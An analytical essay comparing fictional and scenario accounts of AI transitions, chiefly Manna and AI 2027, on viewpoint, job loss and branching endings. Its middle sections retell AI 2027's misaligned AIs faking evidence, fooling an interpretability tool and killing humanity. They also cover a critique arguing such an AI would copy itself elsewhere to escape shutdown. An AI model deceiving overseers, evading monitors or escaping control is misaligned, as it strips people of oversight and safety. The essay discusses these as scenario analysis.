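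In another blog post, *The 21st century*, Stross dismisses the singularity with "Forget it" and does not expect people to reach Jupiter any time soon, though he had put Amber there in the 2030s. He also came to worry about wealthy readers, saying that technology billionaires read cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

In his 2025 reply on LessWrong, Stross called current AI a hype bubble and said he was "pretty certain" it would burst within a few months. It had not burst by October 2026. He also described the space opera he has been writing since 2015, which has no singularity or uploading, but in which belief in them spreads among civilisations as a religion and leads to holy wars.

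## Who tells the story: laboratories and governments, or workers and households

*Accelerando* follows a family that helped cause the transition. Most families would hear about the important decisions late, if at all, and would first notice the change when an employer or a bank started treating them differently. A writer has to decide whether to follow those families or the people making the decisions, and either choice leaves something unexplained.

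A story told from one group's point of view doesn't necessarily favour that group's interests. *AI 2027* mostly follows the leaders of an AI company and makes them look reckless. In the first chapter of *Manna*, the narrator is a 15-year-old on the minimum wage who quite likes the software that gives him orders. Without his father's objections, the chapter could almost be an advertisement for the software. Marshall Brain, who wrote *Manna*, is on the workers' side, but readers couldn't tell that from his choice of narrator alone.

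### The view from a headset

Brain sets the first scene in Cary, North Carolina, at a branch of the burger chain Burger-G. A PC in the back of the restaurant runs a program called Manna, which uses data from the cash registers to estimate when the bins will be full and data from the time clock to track who is at work. Staff wear headsets, and a synthesised voice gives them one small instruction at a time. Someone cleaning the toilets puts out the warning cone, says "OK" and hears the next step. Afterwards, Manna sends a colleague to check the floor and the mirrors.

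The narrator, Jacob, finds this creepy for about a day and then restful, because he can switch his brain off for a whole shift. His father, an airline pilot, tells him he is "nothing but a piece of a robot". But the restaurant is cleaner, and its staff get nearly twice as much done. Burger-G installs Manna across the country and gets rid of more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves it nearly $100 million a year, or about $33,000 for each of them. Everyone had expected robots to replace the people who flip the burgers. Instead, a program replaces their bosses. (The current online text doesn't date any of this. A blog post, *Straight out of Manna* (2006), quotes an older version in which Burger-G goes national in 2011 and has made the cuts by 2012.)

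Manna spreads because other companies have to match Burger-G's costs. In the second chapter, Brain gives each version of the software new powers. Version 2.0 calls people in to work by phone, and version 3.0 can fire them. Version 4.0 hires contractors, such as a firm to repaint the car park, and enforces target times. If the industry average for a cleaning job is 3 minutes 30 seconds and an employee takes 4 minutes 10, the voice in her headset tells her to focus. A friend of Jacob's works whole shifts in a giant shop without meeting a colleague, because the software plans everyone's routes and breaks to keep them apart. He guesses that this is to stop them chatting. Neither he nor Jacob mentions that it would also make it hard for workers to organise.

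Workers could put up with much of this if they could quit, but companies let their Manna systems exchange staff records. By this stage Manna directs about half of American workers, and someone who was often late or slow at one shop can't get a job at another. A person who refuses a few times to come in at ten minutes' notice may never work again. Pay falls to the minimum wage because the only alternative to one Manna employer is another one, or no job.

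The fall in pay is the least convincing step. Detailed records would help employers find the best workers as well as avoid the worst. If a company could see that a rival's cleaner was 20% faster than average, it could offer her 10% more and still profit. Brain seems to think that employers don't need to compete for workers when so many people are looking for jobs, but that explains the pay of average workers better than the pay of fast ones. The companies would probably need an agreement not to poach each other's staff, and Jacob has no way to know whether they have one.

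Professional work changes next. Hospitals divide heart surgery into parts, so that one person opens the chest, another does the grafts and a third closes up. A technician can learn a single part, and soon one qualified surgeon oversees five or ten operations at once. Lawyers' routine work changes in the same way.

Robots can't yet replace the people in headsets because they can't see well enough. In the third chapter, Brain has researchers build a working vision system from 1,000 linked games consoles for $500,000. A few years later, a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000. Within two years, Burger-G is testing a restaurant without staff, where robots follow the instructions that people used to get. Over the years, the headset instructions have already divided each job into steps simple enough for a machine. About half of American workers have low-paid service jobs that robots can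 now do, and hardly anyone has thought about how these people will live.

Jacob stays employed longer than most because he becomes a teacher and then an education administrator. In Brain's fourth chapter, Manna fires him one Friday. It has access to his bank balance, which won't cover the rent, so two robots put him on a bus to state housing. He gets half of a windowless room, 5 feet by 10, in a brown cube with space for 76,800 people, a capacity the government is now doubling. Residents can go for walks, but if they go too far, robots politely turn them back with an excuse, such as a rabid dog. Anyone who insists gets an injection and wakes up in his room.

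### What Jacob can't see

Jacob can describe each change in his own life, but he wasn't there when other people made the decisions behind them. Someone must have agreed that companies could trade staff records, and someone could presumably have sued, but Jacob reports only that the trading happened. A legislature must have replaced welfare payments with compulsory housing, but he says only that the government had "finally figured out" that it was a bad idea to give people on welfare choices. By the time he lives in the housing, he depends on rumours, and some residents think the authorities are putting contraceptives in the river.

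Brain cheats a little to avoid this problem. Jacob knows how much Burger-G saved and what the vision module cost, which a burger cook is unlikely to have learned at work. He also reports that airlines stopped using human pilots without mentioning that his father was a pilot. In passages like these, Jacob is more of a lecturer than a character, and the book loses the personal detail that a worker's account can provide.

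Jacob's narration also obscures the role of people at Burger-G in Manna's decisions. He says that Manna fires people and keeps them on the minimum wage, as if the program had chosen to do so itself. But when it fires one of his friends for being late, it cites paragraph 12.1 of the employee manual, which someone at Burger-G presumably approved. Jacob's father recognized the human role the day he first saw the headset, complaining that it was all for the benefit of Burger-G's founder, Joe Garcia.

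People at the top also overlook those who have less. Jacob complains that the rich ignore the people in the cubes. His roommate Burt replies that Jacob grew up with a swimming pool and never thought about people living on a dollar a day.

In *Review of Marshall Brain, “Manna”*, Widerquist (2014) tells supporters of a basic income that the book's most important part is its warning about squeezed wages and warehoused workers. He describes the workers' housing as humane but highly restricted, while Jacob, the narrator who has to live in it, calls it a prison.

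### How close real workplaces are

Manna does what is usually called *algorithmic management*, in which software does all or part of a manager's job. Live Science's *It Has Come to This* compared a real computer system that directs restaurant workers with the one in the story.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published better evidence from a survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool of this kind, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures cover many sorts of software, so they include firms that use nothing like Manna. The managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but some worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that they couldn't follow the software's logic, or that the software didn't do enough to protect workers' health.

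The managers surveyed still have their jobs, whereas software replaces managers in *Manna*. This is a large difference from the story and may be the main one. But managers aren't the best people to ask what it is like to take a program's orders all day. A survey of the tools each firm uses also provides little evidence about whether firms exchange records on their staff, the practice that causes most of the harm in Brain's version.

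### The view from the committee room

*AI 2027* has fifteen dated chapters before the story branches. The table sorts them by where most of the action takes place.

| Main setting | Chapters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Late 2025; early 2026; January, March, April, June and September 2027 | 7 |
| US government | February, May, August and October 2027 | 4 |
| Chinese leadership | Mid-2026 | 1 |
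| The economy and the public | Mid-2025; late 2026; July 2027 | 3 |

Parts of the February and August 2027 chapters also follow Chinese leaders. Another reader might classify a chapter or two differently, since October 2027 begins with a newspaper story and a public backlash, but most chapters would still follow insiders.

Even the three chapters about the public don't follow anyone in particular. Ordinary people appear mainly as crowd and poll figures. In late 2026, 10,000 of them protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, while 10% consider an AI a close friend. By October, 20% call AI the country's most important problem. Only OpenBrain's researchers, whose position is much like Jacob's, watch their own work disappear. In June 2027 they work in shifts around the clock because they know these are the last months when they can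 contribute.

The AI Futures Project explains in a note that it leaves the public in the background because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. In the scenario, the White House offers people job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market, and concentrates on beating China. In one ending, voters at town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He mentions a committee of experts without giving details and says Congress would be too slow to do the job, and most of the public accepts this.

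*AI 2027* also briefly describes a workplace like the one in *Manna*. In both endings, AIs direct factory workers in 2028, watching through cameras or phones and telling them exactly how to install each part. In one ending the workers get "eye-popping salaries", whereas Jacob in *Manna* got the minimum wage. Both could be right, because investors in *AI 2027* are putting trillions of dollars into new factories and need people immediately, while the unemployed in *Manna* are competing for a fixed number of jobs. Either way, the work probably lasts only until there are enough robots, which in *AI 2027* takes about a year.

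The AI Futures Project also describes job losses in almost the same words in both endings. AIs in government manage the change so well that people "are happy to be replaced". Those AIs are planning to kill everybody in only one of the endings, but a family that knew only about its own income couldn't tell which ending it was in.

### The view from an investment memo

Investors usually know more than Jacob about why companies are cutting staff, but they don't attend OpenBrain's meetings. Citrini and Shah (2026) wrote *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* from an investor's position. Citrini Research is a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah is an AI entrepreneur. They published the essay on 22 February 2026, written as a financial memo from June 2028. They call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface, which OODA Loop reproduces in a piece of the same name.

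Lichtenberg (2026) describes the scenario in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Some of these people, who had high salaries and excellent credit, stop paying their share of $13 trillion in mortgages. Meanwhile, customers get AI to write the software they used to rent, so software companies that private equity firms bought with borrowed money can't repay their lenders. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares has fallen 38%. The economy produces plenty, but the proceeds go to the owners of computers and never reach ordinary consumers, which Citrini and Shah call "Ghost GDP".

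Households matter a great deal in this story, but mostly as borrowers and customers. In a recording by Askwho Casts AI, the section on how layoffs lead to more layoffs takes about five minutes, while the section on how investors' bets depend on each other takes nearly fifteen.

Share prices fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". New American tariffs may also have contributed, since Brady (2026) reported on 24 February that European markets were falling as the tariffs took effect.

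Frank Flight replied for Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. According to Lichtenberg, he pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. He also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would take so much more computing power that its price would rise, and companies would keep any worker who cost less than the computers. This is a sensible objection to the scenario of a collapse by 2028, but it is less reassuring for workers, because their pay still couldn't rise above the cost of the computers and might have to fall with it.

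Flight's main argument was that demand would hold up, because when companies can produce more at lower cost, prices fall, people can afford more, and owners spend or invest their profits. He said the slump could happen only if wages collapsed completely and owners spent none of their income.

That overstates what a slump requires. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods, with workers earning 60 and owners 40, and everybody spends or invests everything. AI then raises possible output to 120, but wages fall to 50 and the owners' share rises to 70. If the owners spend or invest less than a third of their extra 30, total spending falls below the original 100. So a slump could happen even though workers still earn most of what they did before. But companies in the scenario put their savings into more AI, which counts as investment, and this supports Flight.

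If the owners do spend everything, there is no slump and the economy is 20% larger, but the workers are still a sixth poorer. Britain went through a milder version in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels. Lichtenberg reports that the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong took this possibility seriously, though he had mostly agreed with the essay's critics. Allen told him that Britain and America had been in another such pause since the early 1970s. Flight could therefore be right about share prices even if Jacob's father is right about who benefits.

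### One office job in three stories

In *AI 2027*, AIs do a quarter of 2024's remote-work jobs by October 2027, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. Both figures can hold if most of the people who lost those jobs have found new ones or stopped looking. If a third of all jobs in 2024 were remote, for example, AIs would have taken about 8% of all jobs, and roughly one more person would be unemployed for every eight jobs lost.

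One of them might be an insurance analyst who earned $150,000 and now earns $60,000 checking an AI's work. She counts as employed in the statistics that the White House sees. The writer of an investment memo would see a borrower with an excellent record whose mortgage is now too large for her income. If thousands of others are in the same position, her bank is in trouble before the unemployment figures look alarming. A story told from her point of view, as in *Manna*, would include what the new job is like, whether she has a target time for each file, and whether her next employer would learn about one bad month.

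She would just get an email from the personnel department, and she probably wouldn't learn why it happened when it did. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its best AI in July 2027 because weaker rivals have released their own models and are lobbying for rules to slow OpenBrain down. Readers can see that a different decision by a few executives would have given her more time.

The three works also differ on what happens first. In *Manna*, employers break skilled work into pieces and pay less for it well before machines take over. In *AI 2027*, junior programmers struggle to find jobs in late 2026, but people who can manage teams of AIs earn more than ever. In the Citrini scenario, well-paid staff lose their jobs in large numbers. The 11% rise in advertisements for software engineers counts against an early collapse, but it fits *AI 2027* quite well, because total advertisements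 can rise while junior programmers struggle to find work.

### Where the decisions are, and who has to live with them

The case for writing about insiders is that readers who want to change the outcome need to know who could have acted and when. A reader of *AI 2027* can point to the month when the President chose weak security rules. Jacob's account can't provide this kind of information. Burt tells him that nobody can redesign society, a reasonable conclusion given what the two of them know.

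Insiders may also seem more decisive than they are because they get most of the scenes. In *AI 2027*, for example, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so only two people need to change their minds. The AI Futures Project explains the vote to slow down by the members' own fears and by "immense public pressure". Millions of people therefore help decide the most important vote in the story, but readers never meet any of them or learn why the pressure was stronger in one ending than in the other.

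Households are worth writing about because they have to live with the results of the AI transition, and because governments and companies need at least some of them to go along. Stories about them can show why people accept a change that they later regret. Jacob, for example, accepts the headset when he discovers that it makes his shift go faster. Polls showing 60% disapproval of OpenBrain don't show why this happens, and the people who disapprove may also be using its products all day.

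But a single worker's view is limited. Jacob, who is unmarried, tells us little about parents with children to feed, people in poorer countries, or shareholders living on Burger-G's profits. Robinson avoids this problem in *The Ministry for the Future* by using many narrators. A writer with only one or two narrators could at least let them meet someone from the other side. In the first four chapters of *Manna*, Jacob never talks to anyone who chose to install the software. In *AI 2027*, the committee hears from researchers and executives before it votes on Agent-4, but not from anyone whose job Agent-4 could take.

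## Two endings from one beginning

A writer can fit two futures into one story with a branch or a contrast. In a *branch*, the two futures share a past and can't both happen. *AI 2027* branches when the committee votes on Agent-4. In a *contrast*, two societies exist side by side, and a character can travel from one to the other. *Manna* is a contrast because America is still warehousing its unemployed when Jacob leaves for Australia.

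Pairs like these suggest that people have a choice. A branch can also show when they must choose, while a contrast shows the options more clearly.

### The race ending

In October 2027, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits Agent-4's written principles and retrains it a little, and the warning signs go away because Agent-4 is now more careful. About ten human alignment researchers, with help from Agent-3, face 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think 60 times as fast as a person.

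Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, Agent-5, so it faces the same problem its makers had, getting a new AI to share its goals. Those goals are a jumble that Agent-4 doesn't fully understand, so it puts off sorting them out and gives Agent-5 a single aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November, Agent-5 is running inside the company and winning the committee over with faked evidence, including a tool for reading AIs' thoughts that passes every test but wrongly reports that Agent-5's are harmless. China's leader, frightened by his own safety researchers, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

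In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell their own side the same thing about America. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs run factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. A peace treaty in 2029 replaces both countries' AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 wants the land people live on, so it spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray.

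The last scene is set in 2035, when laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. Engineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in something like offices, reading reports and excitedly approving of everything. Their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, which it presumably picked up in training, when it had to impress its evaluators.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, most of the committee wants to slow down. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that half a million copies have been using to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker AIs search the messages for lies, which researchers use to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts. They take frozen copies of Agent-4 from earlier weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. The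 copies can't agree on a story, so their answers contradict each other. This finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It makes research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and it still has the wrong goals. But people can read its plans, so it can't do much to pursue those goals. The researchers try many training methods and check each result by reading the AI's reasoning. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. Safer-2 helps them check Safer-3, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, by April.

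All this narrows OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect what is left of it, the President effectively closes the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. An enlarged committee of ten to twenty executives and officials now controls the AIs. A few members fantasise about taking over the world but worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

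The treaty with China comes in July 2028, and the Vice President wins the election in November. Fusion power, cures for many diseases and a basic income arrive the next year. Around 2030, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that American and Chinese superintelligences have been planning for years. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. The story ends as rockets leave to settle the solar system. The AI Futures Project doesn't decide whether the committee's members give up their power or keep it and end democracy. It finds both outcomes plausible.

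| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| American AI's goals | Wrong | As intended |
| Chinese AI's goals | Wrong | Wrong |
| US-China treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Who knows the real terms | Only the AIs | The AIs and the White House |
| Last scene | Engineered creatures approve of AI research on an Earth without people | People leave to settle the solar system |

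The treaty works almost the same way in both endings. Each country gradually replaces its AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, which enforces the treaty. Neither side has to trust the other. If America broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight 30% of its own machines as well as all of China's.

The negotiations differ in whose interests the AIs serve. In the race ending, two AIs with the wrong goals split the future between them. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and will betray the country for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports the conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives China's leaders a cover story. China's government loses in both endings. The public celebrates the treaty in both, but has good reason to only in the slowdown ending, and can't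 tell from what it sees which ending it is in.

### Why there is a second ending

On AXRP, Lifland gave three reasons, from memory, why the team wrote two endings. The team wanted to work out what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. A single ending in which everyone dies might also have made the team look more certain than it was, and two endings seemed likely to appeal to more readers.

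In the slowdown ending, a few months are enough to solve alignment. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a version that would still end well if a few months weren't enough, but they "had trouble writing anything that seemed realistic". A longer slowdown needed more cooperation between governments than they could make believable. When Filan asked whether humanity gets luckier in the published ending than it should, Lifland agreed.

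That failure is informative, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. It may show that a careful slowdown is unlikely, but it may also show that there is too little room for one in a story that reaches October 2027 with a two-month lead and a stolen AI. A careful slowdown would have been easier to write if the cooperation had started in 2026.

### "Wildly optimistic miracles"

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts most of the scenario but rejects the slowdown ending. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, but the post gives one writer's opinion, not the institute's. The writer calls the race ending the only realistic path in *AI 2027* and says the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

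One of these is that Agent-4 doesn't try to escape while the committee decides its fate. The writer argues that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, would know that a committee might shut it down, and would copy itself elsewhere as a precaution. The team's argument against escape was that an AI gains more by keeping its makers' trust. That is reasonable in the race ending, where Agent-4 does keep their trust. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 follows the same policy and loses everything, so the ending makes sense only if Agent-4 misjudged the risk. This doesn't quite require a miracle, since the vote was close and a clever AI can take a reasonable risk and lose. The team also admits in the scenario's notes that an AI in this position might try to escape.

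MIRI's writer also doubts that an American president or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. Leaders are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight when they needed an AI with a different kind of mind. If one side did roll back its AI, the other would overtake it. If both paused, enthusiasts would take the technology to a third country. The writer thinks only a global moratorium would likely work. The writer also thinks the calm American election is wishful thinking, and expects Trump to try for a third term and cause a huge political split.

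The scenario partly addresses the point about leaders, because its leaders don't become very cautious. They slow down for a few months under intense public pressure, then start racing again.

The most technical objection is about how the researchers arrive at Safer-2. They train an AI, read its thoughts, find that its goals are wrong and try another method. The writer approves of keeping the thoughts in English and not training them to look nice, but warns that selecting strongly for AIs that seem safe can still favour those that hide their goals best. Suppose, for illustration, that one training method in ten gives an AI the right goals, and that reading its thoughts exposes 90% of the bad AIs. Out of 100 methods, the ten good ones pass the check, but so do nine of the 90 bad ones. An AI that passes is then barely more likely to be good than bad. If the check catches 99% instead, only about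 one bad AI passes and the odds improve to roughly eleven to one. The approach therefore depends heavily on how reliably an AI's English reasoning reveals its goals, and the story assumes that it does so well enough.

Two months of research at Safer-1's pace equal more than three years at the normal pace. The speedup is less dramatic than it looks, because people still have to read the results and decide which AIs to trust, and they work no faster than before.

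The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. In an appendix, it says that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". It describes the ending as its best guess at how people might muddle through, with some luck and with virtuous people winning the power struggles, and says this isn't a plan to aim for. MIRI's writer doesn't object to exercises in hope if the author labels them as such, so the two sides mostly disagree about how unlikely the ending is, and neither gives a number. But the label is in an appendix, and many readers will have finished the story without opening it.

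### How much the vote decides

The vote delays superintelligence by only about four months. In February 2028, Safer-3 sets out several strategies, including a compromise with China, but the President chooses to outrace China. In April, some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4 but don't get it. They know that if the model's goals are wrong, nobody will find out until it is too late.

If the committee voted to slow down but the new training method failed in a way that the tests missed, Safer-4 would behave much like Agent-5, and the race ending would happen a few months late. *AI 2027* doesn't include this outcome, although it would be consistent with everything in the scenario up to April 2028. If the method had a 30% chance of working (a figure chosen for illustration), the vote would raise humanity's chances of avoiding disaster from almost nothing to 30% at best. That is a very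 large gain from one committee's decision, but disaster would still be the more likely result.

If the committee trusts Agent-4, therefore, little that happens afterwards can help. If it doesn't, the outcome still depends on whether alignment is easy enough to solve in a hurry, whether China attacks first, and whether anyone on the committee tries to seize power. The lengths of the two endings reflect this. The race ending takes five dated chapters, and the slowdown takes fifteen, as many as the whole story before the vote. Some of the extra space covers the election, but much of it covers things that have to go right.

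In both endings of *AI 2027*, China seeks a pause or slowdown and fails to get one. In the race ending, it asks for a pause in November 2027 and the President refuses. In the slowdown ending, it wants a mutual slowdown in December, and diplomats discuss it, but neither government wants to look as though it is giving in. A branch where Washington accepts might have shown more about people's choices than the vote on Agent-4 does, because an agreement with China, the rival everyone cites as the reason to hurry, would have allowed more time. The team later built *AI 2040* around an agreement of this kind.

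### The other country in *Manna*

In *Manna*, Jacob has no vote on anything, but he gets out of state housing because his father once bought two shares in a company called 4GC in his name. After he has lived there for about a year, two visitors, Linda and Cynthia, tell him about the shares and bring him a catalogue of more than 3,000 pages. Each share entitles one person to live in the *Australia Project*, where robots do the work and everybody has an equal claim on what the robots make. Jacob gives the second share to his roommate, Burt, and they leave the same day. The robots that had kept Jacob from walking away let them go, because the American system now has two fewer people to feed.

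Brain covers the founding of this society in one conversation. Eric Renson, an American from the open-source software movement, saw an early version of Manna and realised where it would lead. He tried to fight it, decided that was impossible, and instead raised $1 trillion by selling a billion shares at $1,000 each. He paid $250 billion for 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback. He also bought mines and factories, and built new factories to make robots. Altogether, making a billion people self-sufficient cost him about $600 billion. Australia's citizens later decided to merge their country with the project.

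Residents agree to nine principles of three words each. Everyone is equal, and nobody owns anything, although people can keep what they have until they die or hand it back for recycling. Each person gets 1,000 credits a week to spend on a share of the available energy and materials. Many people can't use up their allowance, because housing usually costs between 100 and 500 credits and Cynthia's outfit costs six. Another principle is that "nothing is anonymous". The system logs every walk a resident takes and anyone who looks up the record. Offenders go for retraining. Before he signs, Jacob asks about "Live your life" and "Better and better", but not about "Obey the rules".

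During orientation, Jacob gets an implant called Vertebrane, which connects his senses to the project's network. With it he can order goods, look up facts, taste a meal before choosing it, or meet friends while flying through the air. Vertebrane can also run the body. Burt becomes a *Vite*, someone who lives almost entirely in virtual worlds while Vertebrane feeds, washes and exercises him. Researchers are a few years from letting Vites discard their bodies and keep only their brains, on racks. Jacob finds that creepy. In the last scene of Brain's story, Jacob has settled in a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he makes clay pots and grows his own food.

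Jacob asks what would stop someone from using the implants to turn everybody into zombies. Linda, who says she is no engineer, answers that Vertebrane learns things instead of running programs and has a stricter moral code than most people. The early systems did run human-written code, "but we advanced beyond it fairly quickly". In one ending of *AI 2027*, everyone dies because the problem of making an AI moral goes unsolved, but here the project solved it before Jacob arrived. Linda's explanation isn't very reassuring, because people also learn consciously instead of running programs, and others deceive them all the time.

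### A happy ending without a transition

The hopeful half of *Manna* therefore has hardly any transition of its own. A writer who added one would have to explain why a billion people trusted a stranger with $1,000 each, and how the poorest of them paid. A share would cost nearly three years' income for the people Burt mentions who live on a dollar a day. Australia's government would need a reason to sell half a continent. The writer would also have to explain the budget, since $600 billion is only $600 per shareholder for land, mines, factories and robots. That might be enough if the first robots could build all the others, but somebody would have had to invent them and keep rivals from doing the same.

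Part of this transition is happening around Jacob, who learns from a presentation in Brain's sixth chapter that 400,000 people are arriving every day. At that rate, moving a billion people would take nearly seven years, and about 17 million newcomers would be in the six-week orientation at any one time. It would be by far the largest migration in history.

The contrast does have an advantage over a branch, because America and Australia have similar robots at the same time. Readers can see what Brain thinks ownership does to people's lives without having to imagine an alternative history. But Australia also has constant surveillance, machines with reliable morals, and residents who have agreed to the rules, so the comparison can't show that sharing the robots would be enough by itself.

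The story is also an odd illustration of choice. Brain asks readers which future society will follow, yet the founder of the good society concluded that he couldn't change the bad one. Jacob gets out only because his father once spent $2,000 on shares. His neighbours without shares have to stay, even if they would prefer Australia, and a billion shares would cover only about one in eight of the people alive in 2026.

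### More than two futures

The Centre for Future Generations took a broader approach in July 2025, with five scenarios and two endings for each. Scenario planners often build such sets from a list of uncertainties, such as whether AI progress flattens out and whether governments cooperate. Six yes-or-no questions already give 64 possible worlds, so planners keep a few that are consistent and clearly different.

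A set of scenarios can include futures that a story with a late branch can't reach. By the time the committee votes in *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI with the wrong goals is already running the company's research, so neither ending can show a world where AI progress stalled in 2026. Some of the centre's scenarios do have progress flattening out. Both endings also leave out a possibility raised by MIRI's writer, who expects disaster soon but thinks the world may still have decades, and that people who reach 2050 without handing the planet to AI will probably be all right.

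Five scenarios that differ from the beginning would each have less detail. *AI 2027* has 35 dated chapters, and its two endings share the first fifteen. The five scenarios couldn't share much, so with the same total number of chapters, each would get seven, including both of its endings. That would hardly leave room for the theft of Agent-2 or the questioning of its frozen successors, which are the passages where a reader can say exactly which step seems wrong.

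Adding more endings doesn't solve the problem of probability, either. Readers can mistake a single ending for a certainty and two endings for a coin toss, although the team thought the race ending was more likely. Ten endings that are merely possible give readers even less idea of what to expect. As an easy improvement, MIRI's writer suggested that Kokotajlo, who has run many tabletop exercises, go back through his notes and count how often each kind of ending came up.

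## The Ministry for the Future as a structural model

In Kim Stanley Robinson's *The Ministry for the Future*, the world recovers over decades, through measures that each help a little and mostly start late. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, one committee vote largely decides whether humanity survives. Robinson set his earlier climate novels in a later age, after the damage was done. He started this one with roughly the banks, governments and technology of 2020 and worked forwards, so nearly all of the story takes place during the transition to a better world.

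### How the novel fills the decades

The novel opens in 2025 with a heat wave in India. In very hot and humid air, sweat can't evaporate, so people can't cool down even in the shade. Twenty million people die in a weekend, according to Topanga New Times. Frank May, an American aid worker, survives but never recovers.

The other main character is Mary Murphy, a former Irish foreign minister who runs a new agency in Zurich. Governments set it up under the Paris Agreement to speak for people not yet born, but gave it little money and no power over anyone. The Australian Book Review describes its founding as mere symbolism.

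A weak agency is useful to a novelist whose story spans decades. Mary can't give orders, so she has to persuade people, and readers learn how each institution works from its reasons for refusing. Much of this happens in meetings, which Robinson defended in an interview in Murphy's (2024) *Unlocking institutional imagination*. He said that people often don't know that another country or institution has a similar problem, and that meetings help to create "a new nervous system between organizations". He still presented some of the novel's meetings only as notes, to spare readers the full scene.

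The book has 106 chapters, averaging about five pages each. Scenes with Mary or Frank alternate with essays, riddles, an encyclopedia article, a chapter narrated by a photon, and about twenty eyewitness accounts, mostly by unnamed people. Robinson calls the eyewitness account his great discovery in *Response* (2021), his reply to an online seminar about the novel. Eyewitnesses usually speak years after the event, so they know whether the change lasted, and they can skip the build-up and say what they think it meant. They can recount in a page or two a strike that would take a whole chapter to dramatise.

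Stross used news bulletins to cover the same sort of gap, but an eyewitness can recount events firsthand and give an opinion on them. The drawback is that readers keep meeting characters who never return. Some reviewers complained that explanation crowded out the characters, and Current Affairs' *The Ministry for the Future, or Do Authors Dream of Electric Jeeps* (2021) calls the book longer than it needs to be.

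### A number that keeps getting worse

With so many narrators, readers need some way to tell whether things are improving. Robinson uses the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and over 410 when the novel came out. He also takes a timetable from the Paris Agreement, which requires governments to take stock of their progress every five years. *‘The Ministry for the Future’ Imagines A Dark But Hopeful Future*, an extract from the novel, begins with that clause of the treaty.

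The carbon dioxide level keeps rising for much of the book, even after people start taking sensible measures, and falls only towards the end. This delay is realistic. People emit roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and oceans and plants absorb about half. Every 7.8 billion tonnes left in the air adds one part per million, so the level rises by about 2.5 parts per million a year. If emissions fell by a quarter and absorption stayed the same, the level would still rise by about 1.3 a year. Governments could therefore make record emissions cuts every year while the level kept reaching new highs.

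Robinson can therefore let a policy work without ending the story. He calls the 2030s "the zombie years" because civilisation "had been killed but it kept walking the Earth" (quoted by Bradley in *It's Science Over Capitalism*). Because no minister can lower the number with a speech, readers have reason to believe it when it does fall.

### The carbon coin

Mary's main project is a new digital currency, the *carbon coin*, which the world's big central banks issue together. Anyone who takes carbon dioxide out of the air, or who owns coal or oil and agrees to leave it in the ground, earns coins in proportion to the amount. They can exchange the coins for ordinary money, and long-term bonds with a guaranteed payout encourage investors to keep their coins.

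Suppose an oil company owns a field that would release 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and earn it $3 billion in profit. If it gets one coin per tonne and a coin is worth $50, leaving the oil alone pays $5 billion. But if the company expects the coin to drop below $30 before it can sell its coins, it will drill. So the scheme needs a believable promise about the coin's future value. Central banks can make one because they create the dollars and euros they would need to buy the coins back. Central banks are also few in number, and Topanga New Times reckons convincing fewer than a hundred people at the largest ones would be enough.

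Robinson got the idea from a paper by Delton Chen. The idea resembles *quantitative easing*, in which central banks create money to buy financial assets, except that this money pays for work on the climate. Paying $50 a tonne to prevent all of today's emissions would cost about $2 trillion a year, and that much new money might cause inflation. The economist Suresh Naidu asked whether plain cash payments would work just as well, and Robinson replied that he didn't know.

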